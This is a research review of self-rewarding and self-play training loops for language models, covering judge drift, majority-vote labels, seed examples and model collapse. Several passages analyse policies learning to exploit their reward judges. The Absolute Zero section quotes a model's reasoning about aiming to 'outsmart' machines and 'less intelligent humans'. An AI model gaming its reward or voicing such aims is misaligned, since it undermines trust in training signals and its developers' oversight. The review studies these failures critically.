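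The most encouraging result comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge outputs a calibrated probability that an answer is correct, meaning that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be right. They fitted the calibration once, on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and then froze the judge. A policy with 1.7 billion parameters trained against it for 100 steps, with these results on a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems:

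| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same large model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of growing exploitation, but the ordinary judge's also stayed below it, by 9 to 13 points. Calibration of this kind rescales scores without changing their order, so it can't make a convincing wrong answer rank below a correct one. The lack of visible exploitation is more likely due to the short training and to both judges coming from a model about 15 times the size of the policy. The results come from a company testing its own model, with one run per reward.

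The judge was less well calibrated on problems that the policy mostly failed. It gave answers to these problems an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved to 74.1% on the benchmark, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of wrong answers that the judge rated as probably correct stayed at 9% to 10% over 50 steps, so the policy was not visibly learning to exploit the judge's overconfidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but did not test this.

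## Retraining the judge alongside the policy

A frozen judge gives the policy a fixed target to exploit and never learns to assess the kinds of answer the policy produces later. Retraining could keep the judge up to date, but it requires new verdicts. If the judge supplies those verdicts itself, retraining may only make it more confident in its mistakes.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured both risks in one experiment. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered questions from a safety dataset, judged its own answers and trained on its verdicts for three rounds. GPT-5 stood in for ground truth. At the start, it approved 89.9% of the answers and agreed with 84.8% of the model's verdicts. The researchers then flipped some of the correct verdicts to see how much error the loop could tolerate:

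| Correct verdicts flipped | Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Answers approved by GPT-5 after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 92.2% |
| 5% | 80.6% | 90.2% |
| 15% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 80% | 17.0% | 11.6% |

A control version kept the judge frozen. Both versions shared the first update, which lowered approval by only about 0.5 points when 15% of the correct verdicts were flipped. Over the next two rounds, approval fell by a further 12.8 points when the judge kept changing with the policy and by 0.1 points when it was frozen. With 80% flipped, approval fell by a further 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. Most of the damage therefore came from letting bad verdicts change the judge that issued the next ones.

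Self-judging still helped when the verdicts were accurate enough. Approval rose even with no correction, and it reached 95.6% when the researchers corrected some of the wrong verdicts. But approval fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, without any flipped verdicts, for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose initial agreement was 71.8%. A developer can estimate this agreement before starting a loop. About 200 labelled answers would measure a rate near 85% to within 5 points. A high rate doesn't guarantee that the loop will work, though, because the level at which loops start to fail depends on the model and the task.

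Zhu and colleagues also tried a compromise between freezing the judge and letting it drift. Before each round, they worked out which changes to the model's weights would alter its verdicts on 16 sample answers, which need no labels. They then halved that part of every training update. With this restriction, the smaller model ended at 84.4% approval instead of 45.4%, while three stronger models lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points compared with unrestricted training.

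### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the design that Zhu and colleagues tested. Yuan and Pang's team started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 evaluations of answers. A model had written the evaluations, and the team kept only those whose scores ranked the answers as people had.

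The resulting model then went through two rounds of self-rewarding training:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The current model writes four answers to each and scores every answer out of 5, three times over.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair.
4. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

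The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The researchers compared the model's verdicts with held-out human rankings at each stage:

| Training so far | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 65.1% |
| Plus the 1,630 evaluations | 78.7% |
| Plus one self-rewarding round | 80.4% |
| Plus a second self-rewarding round | 81.7% |

The judge did not get worse, although it received no new human verdicts after the start. But the initial evaluations contributed 13.6 points of the improvement, and the two self-rewarding rounds contributed only 3.0. The smaller gain is uncertain because the test set had 541 examples.

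The policy improved more clearly. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the two rounds. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers also preferred the later models by larger margins. But the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have affected the scores. Accuracy on the GSM8K math problems, which have an answer key, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off in practice, and they tested only one model.

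With smaller models, of around 7 billion parameters, the gains can fade after a few rounds. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, attribute this to forced choices. If two answers are equally good, the judge still has to prefer one, and the policy then trains on an arbitrary distinction as if it were certain. Their method has the previous round's judge rank the same answers and measures how consistent the two rankings are. The consistency rate, C, then softens the labels:

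loss = C · (loss if the label is right) + (1 − C) · (loss if the label is reversed)

At C = 1, the policy trains on the label unchanged. At C = 0.5, the two terms have equal weight and favor opposite answers, so the policy learns to prefer neither. The method improved both consistency and benchmark results. It works best on arbitrary choices, because these tend to change from one round to the next. A lasting bias, such as a preference for long answers, would make both judges agree and leave C high.

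### What convergence guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence theorem for self-rewarding loops. Its judge is simpler than the one Yuan and colleagues used, which wrote out an evaluation. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself assigns to it, so the answer the model was already most likely to write gets the highest reward.

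With unlimited samples, each round raises every answer's probability to the same power, greater than 1, and rescales the results to add up to 100%, as sampling at a low temperature does. Suppose the power is 2, and a model gives one wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. The wrong answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If the correct answer had started at 60%, its probability would have risen in the same way.

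The theorem limits how often the model is still unsure after T rounds, meaning that it gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less:

share of unsure prompts ≲ 1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here n is the number of self-generated pairs per round, c is the lowest probability of any favourite answer in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite answer and its runner-up. The term κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for the favourite answer. The symbol ≲ means the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors.

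The formula does not depend on whether the favourite answer is correct. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They describe a later stage of efficient statistical learning, but the theorem still measures the same confidence, and the n samples that raise it all come from the model. If a model's favourite answer is right on 70% of questions and stays the favourite, the loop converges to 70% accuracy. That may improve on sampling from the original model, which sometimes gave other answers, but the loop adds no information about which answers are right.

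Extra rounds can at most halve Fu and colleagues' bound. As they emphasise, the influence of a poor starting model, which enters through the term containing κ₀, fades exponentially with the number of rounds. But κ₀ can't exceed 1/c by definition, so that term is never larger than the 1/√c beside it. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer has also lost its variety, which is a form of model collapse, although Fu and colleagues present the result as a safeguard against collapse.

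### Training the judge on successive policies

A judge can also learn from preference pairs ranked by how the answers were produced. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate policy and reward model, each with 8 billion parameters. The policy first trains on pairs that the reward model has ranked. The old and new versions of the policy then answer the same prompts, and the reward model trains to prefer the new version's answers. Finally, the policy trains again with the updated reward model.

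The order of these pairs is right only if training improved the policy. If the policy instead learned to exploit the reward model, the new answers contain the exploit, and training on these pairs makes the reward model score it even higher. Shi and colleagues use two safeguards. They continue only if the new policy wins at least 60% of comparisons with the old one, and they discard pairs in which the new answer scores much lower than the old one. But both checks use the old reward model's scores, so an answer that exploits that model passes.

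Shi and colleagues' method, which retrains the reward model, raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 scores, from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%, even though they used all the prompts and Shi and colleagues' method used only two thirds of them. Retraining the reward model can't explain the whole difference, because the new method already led by 38.4% to 33.6% after the first policy update, when both methods had used the original reward model. The methods also differed in learning rate, and the new one selected the best saved version of the policy.

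There is better evidence that the reward model itself improved. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 9.3 points. The updated reward model also worked better for training a different policy, Mistral-7B, which reached a win rate of 46.8% with it and 42.0% with the original.

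The full method mixes the old-versus-new comparisons with pairs that the original reward model ranked itself. Shi and colleagues tested each type of data alone:

| Reward model trained on | Effect on the policy, compared with the mix | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rankings only | 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, 3.5 on the harder Arena-Hard | No significant decline |
| Old-versus-new comparisons only | Smaller decline | Slight decline |

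Training the reward model on its own rankings preserved its general accuracy but did little to help it judge the new policy's answers. Training it on the comparisons helped it judge those answers but lowered its general accuracy somewhat. The version that kept its accuracy produced the weaker policy, which suggests that an accuracy score on a fixed benchmark can fail to show that a reward model is out of date.

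### J-Zero

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, retrain the judge for longer and never use its own scores as labels. Their loop has three roles. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger and Solver start as copies of one language model, Qwen3-4B-Base in the main analysis, and the Judge is a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each iteration has three stages:

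1. The Challenger trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the Solver scores poorly, with penalties for repetitive or badly formatted tasks.
2. The Solver trains for 15 steps to score well, using the tasks on which its scores vary most.
3. The Judge trains for 8 steps on equal numbers of two kinds of preference pair.

In a role pair, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task, and the Solver's answer is labeled as better because only the Solver has trained to answer tasks. In a decomposition pair, the Challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks, the Solver answers each one, and the Challenger combines the results. This combined answer is labeled as better than the one the Solver gives in a single attempt.

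The loop kept improving through all ten iterations, whereas R-Zero, which rewards agreement among a model's own answers, peaked after two. Chu and colleagues also ran versions without some of the Judge's training. The scores are averages over benchmarks:

| Judge | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training of any part | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
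| Retrained on role pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Retrained on decomposition pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Retrained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Freezing the Judge lowered scores by 1.66 points on checkable tasks and 4.44 on open-ended ones. With the Judge frozen, scores rose about as fast as with retraining for about three iterations, then levelled off. The frozen version still achieved 82% of the full gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Retraining mattered more on open-ended tasks, but other language models scored those benchmarks and may favour some of the same kinds of answers as the Judge. With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Judge, retraining added 0.56 points on checkable tasks and 2.75 on open-ended ones. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model served as Challenger and Solver, the whole method raised the untrained model's scores by only 1.89 points on checkable tasks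 and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

To check the assumed labels, Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8 and counted how often it chose the answer that the label preferred. The last row below averages the two kinds of pair:

| Preference pair | First iteration | Late iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Solver over Challenger | 87.9% | About 66% |
| Combined answer over single attempt | 21.1% | About 70–80% |
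| Equal mix of both | 54.5% | About 70% |

The role labels became less reliable as the Challenger wrote harder tasks, which both models answered badly. The decomposition labels were mostly wrong for the first three iterations because the Solver could not yet answer the subtasks reliably. Chu and colleagues conclude that at least one kind of pair always gives the Judge a usable signal. But the Judge trains on both kinds at once, and in the first iteration the combined labels were barely more accurate than chance.

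That did little visible harm, perhaps because the updates were small. The Judge trained on 512 pairs per iteration, 64 at each step. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the ten iterations. On the hardest pairs, where the worse answer has the more polished style, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, which suggests that the Judge had not just learned to prefer elaborate answers.

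Labels that are right 70% of the time helped this Judge, while a similar rate of agreement led to collapse in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The two figures measure different things, but the source of the errors probably matters too. In J-Zero, wrong labels need not match errors the Judge already makes, so they don't systematically reinforce its bias. The Judge can still come to share the Solver's errors, because role pairs always favour the Solver, including any bad habit it has picked up. Decomposition pairs correct the habit only if it disappears when the Solver works on subtasks.

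The phrase "from Zero Data" in the paper's title describes the loop but not its starting point. The Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on a large set of curated preferences. It scored 92.6% on RM-Bench before the loop began, and most of the Solver's improvement was possible without retraining it. The researchers also used the benchmarks to decide when to stop, ending each run once its average score on either group of tasks began to fall. Without such an outside check, a developer would not have known to stop R-Zero after two iterations.

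A modest batch of careful human verdicts could plausibly match an iteration of training on the assumed labels. If label errors are random and a fraction p of the labels are right, each label carries about (2p − 1)² times as much information as a correct one. At p = 0.7, this is 16%, so the 512 pairs in a late iteration are worth about 80 correct labels. At p = 0.545, they are worth about four. This estimate is rough because real errors are not fully random and human labels contain errors too.

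### Fresh labels for the current policy

Retraining a judge alongside the policy avoids circularity if the judge's training targets come from outside the loop. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025) trains an evaluator to predict how much reward a policy will earn from its results in a few test scenarios. After each policy update, the evaluator trains on the rewards that recent policies actually earned in the environment. The policy loses reward when the prediction is wrong, which encourages it to behave in ways that are easy to assess.

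Deshmukh and colleagues proved that when the evaluator is fixed, a heavier penalty for wrong predictions cannot increase the policy's return and generally lowers it, because only the policy can adapt. Training the evaluator as well reduces this trade-off. In six simulated environments, applying the penalty while training both reduced evaluation error and kept returns competitive.

For open-ended language tasks, the equivalent outside signal is usually human preference. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the standard procedure for collecting it repeatedly. A reward model trains on all the human comparisons so far, and the policy trains against that reward model. The updated policy then writes new pairs of answers, people choose the better answer in each pair, and their choices are added to the comparisons for the next round. The newest real data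 therefore always covers the current policy's answers.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers of production systems rarely train on human feedback in a single pass. They keep updating their preference data and reward models. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, as a case in which people labelled new answers from the best current policy. Human evaluators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of much larger models without such training, but that comparison tests the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the later labels helped. Yuan and colleagues say Meta's Llama 2 chat models used more than a million human annotations, and Shi and colleagues consider continual relabelling too labour-intensive to scale.

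Training may need far fewer labels if they are collected while it runs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the policy together as each batch of preferences comes in. With Google's Gemma models, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the result of training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. The researchers expect 1 million labels to match the result of 1 billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

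Recency accounts for only part of that tenfold saving. The method also estimates where the reward model is uncertain, chooses comparisons likely to be informative, and adds a small positive amount to each reward to keep training stable. A fair test of recency alone would collect the same number of labels by the same rule, once on outputs from the starting policy and once on outputs from the changing one.

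There is still reason to expect fresh labels to be worth more, because training on a fixed set of preferences is limited by the answers that the set covers (*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, 2025). Suppose a policy that never used to invent citations now does so in 5% of its answers. About 95 of 1,000 fresh pairs will compare an answer that has an invented citation with one that doesn't, while none of 200,000 pairs from the original policy will.

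Fresh labels, like a simulator's newest recordings, may need extra weight, because those 95 comparisons make up less than 0.5% of the data when added to 20,000 older pairs. Rarer problems require a different way of choosing pairs. If the policy invents citations in only 0.1% of its answers, 1,000 random pairs will include about two useful comparisons.

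## How few human examples can steer self-generated tasks

J-Zero's Challenger writes the problems that its Solver answers, and several other language-model loops divide the work the same way. In such a loop, the problems can drift as well as the answers, becoming repetitive, ambiguous or unlike anything people need solved. J-Zero scores answers with a trained judge, while the simplest alternative is to score them by a vote among the Solver's own answers to the same problem.

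### Labels from a majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one model and no problems or answers. Each iteration of their loop has five steps:

1. The Challenger trains for 5 steps to write math problems on which the Solver's answers disagree.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver answers each one 10 times.
3. The most common answer to each problem becomes its label, whether or not it is right.
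4. The loop keeps a problem only if 3 to 7 of the 10 answers match the label.
5. The Solver trains for 15 steps to give the labelled answers.

The Challenger's reward for a problem, which cannot fall below zero, is:

reward = 1 − 2 · |p − ½| − repetition penalty

Here p is the fraction of answers that match the label, and the penalty is the fraction of the batch in the same cluster of similarly worded problems. Before the penalty, the Challenger's reward for a problem is 1 if five of the ten answers match the label and 0.2 if nine do. But nine matching answers usually make a more reliable label than five, so the Challenger gets little reward for the problems with the most reliable labels.

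Huang and colleagues checked the labels of a 4-billion-parameter model against two stronger models:

| Iteration | Labels correct according to GPT-4o | Labels correct according to Gemini | Solver's average math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two reference models' estimates of label accuracy differ by 8 to 14 points, but both decline steeply. The GPT-4o estimates come from 200 problems per iteration, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a 16-point fall. The problems had become harder. The first-iteration Solver answered 59% of the first iteration's problems correctly but only 47% of the third's. Huang told VentureBeat that the decline in label accuracy was a fundamental problem for self-evolving systems.

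The untrained model scored 42.6, so most of the improvement came in the first iteration. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, R-Zero peaked after two iterations instead of three. Wrong labels do not fully explain the later decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first iteration, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a form of model collapse also contributes.

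Sharing weights between the two roles made the loop less stable. When one model acted as both Challenger and Solver, 63.4% of the first iteration's labels were correct, compared with 71.0% for separate models, and the score fell in every later iteration.

### Answers from code and documents

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the vote with a Python interpreter. One model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then gets two of the three and has to work out the third, which may be the output, an input that would produce it, or the program. Python also checks the answer. The loop rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The second run catches many random programs but not all, since one that prints the result of a coin toss would pass half the time.

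Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. Training on self-generated tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and math benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6.

The choice of problems mattered even when the answers were correct. In a separate set of tests, the average score fell from 46.8 to 43.8 when Zhao and colleagues no longer showed the Challenger its earlier problems or asked it for different ones. Training only the Solver lowered the average from 46.8 to 45.4. Execution constrains only the part of the output that Python can check. A version trained from a Llama model sometimes produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent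 machines and less intelligent humans".

No program can return the answer to most questions about history or biology. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) took answers from 20,000 documents instead. The Challenger reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the Solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The Challenger therefore has information that the Solver lacks, even though both are the same model.

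With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average over 11 benchmarks reached 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them. The choice of documents also steered what the model learned:

| Documents | Math average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| General | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematical | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

A document is weaker ground truth than an executed program because a model still has to turn it into a question. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the passage gives the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The Challenger invents another planet with a moon and chooses the moon's distance so that the answer is close to the number in the passage. That number comes from a real document, but it is the right answer only if the Challenger's geometry is correct.

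### Adding a small set of human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which keeps R-Zero's voting and adds a small set of human examples. The examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. One version of R-Few uses 1% of the collection (about 2,320 examples), and the other uses 5% (about 11,600).

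The human examples are used both to prompt the Challenger and to train the Solver. Each time the Challenger writes a problem, its prompt includes zero to five randomly chosen examples. With zero, the Challenger works as it does in R-Zero, which leaves room for new kinds of problem. The Solver trains on a mix of human examples and the Challenger's problems, limited in both cases to those it currently solves about 30% to 70% of the time. The paper also describes a measure of how closely a new problem resembles the human ones, but the formula for the Challenger's reward does not include this measure.

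The labels on the Challenger's own problems still come from a majority vote, so the human answers can improve them only indirectly, through a better Solver or clearer problems.

The results below are averages over nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
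|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero, which uses self-play without human examples, raised the average score by 6.3 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger one. Adding 2,320 human examples to R-Zero raised the scores by a further 1.7 and 1.4 points. Adding 11,600 instead raised them by 2.5 and 3.0 points, which closed about 40% of the gap between R-Zero and General-Reasoner for the smaller model.

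R-Few's lead over General-Reasoner with the larger model depends on one benchmark. On AMC, a small set of competition problems, R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. Without AMC, the averages are 54.8 for R-Few and 54.9 for General-Reasoner. AMC also accounts for half of the gain that the 1% version made over R-Zero with this model. R-Few's matching a model trained on 20 times as many human examples is still a strong result, but the evidence that it surpassed that model is weak.

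### Prompts or training items

A developer with 2,000 human examples would want to know which of the two uses produced the gain. Yu and colleagues' ablations do not answer this, because every version keeps the human examples in both places. They removed other parts of the 5% version, using the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Math average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
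| Challenger not trained | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No initial training of the Challenger on the output format | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No selection of problems by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |

(The paper's text gives the cost of not training the Challenger as 1.9 and 1.0 points, but those are the differences for the version without the initial format training.)

R-Few with an untrained Challenger averaged 68.0 in mathematics and 37.4 in general reasoning, slightly more than R-Zero with a trained Challenger, which averaged 67.6 and 36.3. Human examples may therefore be able to substitute for training the Challenger. However, the two systems also select problems differently, and the comparison again doesn't separate the effects of the two uses of the examples.

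Four runs would separate the uses, with the same examples placed in the prompts only, in the Solver's training only, in both and in neither. A fifth run should train the Solver on the human examples without any self-play, because 11,600 labelled problems are enough to improve a model on their own. Huang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with R-Zero and a human-labelled dataset. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 44.3 over ten benchmarks with R-Zero's problems, 45.0 with the human-labelled ones and 45.7 with a mixture.

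Running R-Zero first and then training on labelled data gave the best result, beating labelled data alone by 2.35 points. This is consistent with Li and Zou's theorem for linear regression, in which real data at the end of training removes errors left by synthetic data. It also suggests that some human examples may help more after the loop than inside it. R-Few was not compared with that schedule, so the best way to use its examples is still unknown.

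### Drift and lost variety

Yu and colleagues tracked the Challenger's problems during training. In R-Zero, a score for the variety of two-word sequences fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but the problems had become far longer, and longer texts contain more distinct two-word sequences even if their content is no more varied. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. Problems became harder in both systems, but they attribute much of R-Zero's increase in difficulty to length rather than deeper reasoning.

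The human examples also influenced which subjects the model improved in. When Yu and colleagues sampled WebInstruct examples from a single subject, the largest gains tended to be in that subject. Mathematics examples helped most widely, and there were strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics. A small set of examples can therefore steer the loop, including towards the wrong subjects if it is badly chosen.

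*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for putting examples in the prompts. The researchers had models write 1,000 tasks under each of several conditions and used the Vendi score to estimate the number of distinct kinds of task. Without examples, the two most varied models scored 12.0 and 11.1. A set of 175 seed tasks scored 20.0, and prompting that drew on the whole set produced tasks that scored 29.1. Other ways of using the seeds, such as repeatedly rewriting one task, produced tasks with variety closer to that of the seed set. The experiment shows that a few seeds can broaden what a Challenger writes, but not that the effect lasts through a loop, because no model was trained on the tasks.

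A loop can also preserve variety without human examples. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. The penalty misses repetition in two ways. It compares only problems in the same batch, so the Challenger can reuse an old idea in a later iteration. It also compares wording, so it treats a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as different from one about cars and wheels even if the same equations solve both.

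Their system keeps a memory of earlier problems and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare the reasoning the problems require, a separate coding model turns each problem into a short Python program, and another model measures how similar the programs are. The Solver also trains on a mixture in which 30% of the problems come from this memory, a limited form of data accumulation.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, the math average reached 50.7 after three iterations and 52.6 after five, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. The loop used no human examples, but the coding model and the similarity model brought in outside information. Neither model needs the correct answer to a problem to detect that it is a repeat. But more variety does not make the majority vote more accurate, so it addresses only one of R-Zero's weaknesses.

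### What 1% and 5% measure

The percentages in R-Few are shares of WebInstruct, not of the training data. Yu and colleagues do not report β, the share of human examples in the Solver's batches, but their settings allow a rough estimate. The Solver trains for 100 steps on batches of 512 problems, or 51,200 problems in total. If each human example appeared once, β would be 4.5% in the 1% version and 23% in the 5% version. The difficulty filter would lower these figures, and repeated use of examples would raise them.

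The effective weight of the human examples is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues give these examples an extra reward with a weight of 2, but the Solver trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards for each problem to have the same spread, which would largely cancel a bonus that every correct answer to that problem receives.

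The Challenger sees the same examples many times. If its prompts contain 2.5 examples on average, its 50 training steps with batches of 512 would show it about 64,000 examples. Each example would appear about 28 times in the run with 2,320 examples, and between five and six times in the run with 11,600. Because the set is fixed, no fresh real data is added to address mistakes that the Solver develops later. R-Few's training lasted ten cycles, and Yu and colleagues describe the effect as delaying R-Zero's plateau. It is unknown whether a fixed set can prevent a decline over a much longer run.

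The starting models had already learned from vast amounts of human text, so the 2,320 examples were only part of the human data involved. That earlier training is why the models could write and solve math problems before the loop began. The examples may mainly direct abilities the model already has. The same number would probably be much less useful to a model that knew little about the subject.

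The benchmarks also favour tasks with short, checkable answers. Majority voting needs answers that can match, so it doesn't work for essays, where two good answers will always differ. Yu, Mou and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most self-play research concerns verifiable tasks. They list the right quantity and distribution of seed data among the open questions.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried open-ended instructions, using a reward model as the judge and no outside prompts. In some experiments the self-play loop degenerated into nonsense. With one of the reward models, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful. Adding a quality score from a frozen copy of the starting model stabilised training. GPT-4o preferred the final model to the starting model in 40.6% of comparisons,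 against 40.9% for a model trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. The reward models had already been trained on preference data, so the loop still relied on an outside signal. The experiment did not test whether a few human prompts would have kept the tasks useful.

### Checking problems before they enter training

Human examples influence the problems the Challenger writes, but they do not stop bad ones from reaching the Solver. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict check at that point. One 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. The check admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Pu and colleagues trained the model with and without the check, and rewarded the Solver either for predicting the true output or for agreement among its own 16 answers. They repeated the experiment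 in a toy programming language in which every valid program has exactly one output.

| Check on problems | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Below 1% | 18–38% |

The model improved with the check on, even when its reward never used the true output. Without the check, no reward prevented collapse in Python. The Challenger began writing programs whose output depended on factors like random ordering, so even the "true" output was a poor training signal. Such programs cannot be written in the toy language, where a reward based on the true output kept accuracy near its starting level. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes from these experiments that collapse is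 the default if either the check or the reward fails. That overstates the role of the reward, since the agreement reward worked well with the check on.

Giving the Challenger access to true outputs did not make up for a missing check, and it sped up collapse when the Solver was rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the Challenger's cleaner problems, on which the Solver's answers could more easily converge, whether or not they were right.

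Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the failed programs through, using agreement as the Solver's reward:

| Failed programs admitted | Accuracy on held-out output prediction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

At a 5% leak, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems had risen from 16 to 44 points, long before the held-out score collapsed. At 40%, an average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. The exact thresholds are uncertain, because in another run a 5% leak that began after 150 clean steps lowered held-out accuracy to 48%, far below the result of the run that leaked from the start.

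These results qualify the case for a few human examples. For code, automatically checking every problem helped more than any change in the reward, and it needed no human labels. R-Zero and R-Few have no such check for general questions. They filter questions by how often the Solver's answers agree, so a question can pass even when those answers share a mistake.

The strict check also left the loop short of new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the Challenger's proposals entered the pool, mainly because few were still at a useful difficulty for the Solver. Progress slowed and then stopped as the model reused old problems. Admitting some failed programs did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding external tasks to the fixed starting set, but they did not test how many the loop would need.

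## Where to spend a limited supply of real data

A real trial that corrects the simulator may not improve the judge, yet an error in either one can make the other worse. A developer who must divide one supply of real data among the parts therefore has to consider both how large each error is and how it affects the other parts.

### Two parts that pass on their errors

If a simulator shows objects snapping into the gripper and the judge retrains on that footage, the judge learns to accept bad grasps. The policy then makes more of them, which takes the simulator into states it predicts poorly.

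The one-variable recursion extends to this case. Again, the values are invented and describe no actual system. In each round, each part keeps 0.9 of its own error and takes on 0.2 of the other's:

simulator error next round = (1 − a) · (0.9 · simulator error + 0.2 · judge error) + s

judge error next round = (1 − b) · (0.2 · simulator error + 0.9 · judge error) + s

As before, s is the new error per round, and a and b measure how strongly real data corrects the simulator and the judge.

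The simulator and the judge are each stable on their own, because their old error shrinks by 10% a round. When they train on each other without correction and start with equal errors, both errors grow by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 a round. A developer who tested each one with a perfect version of the other would wrongly conclude that the loop was safe.

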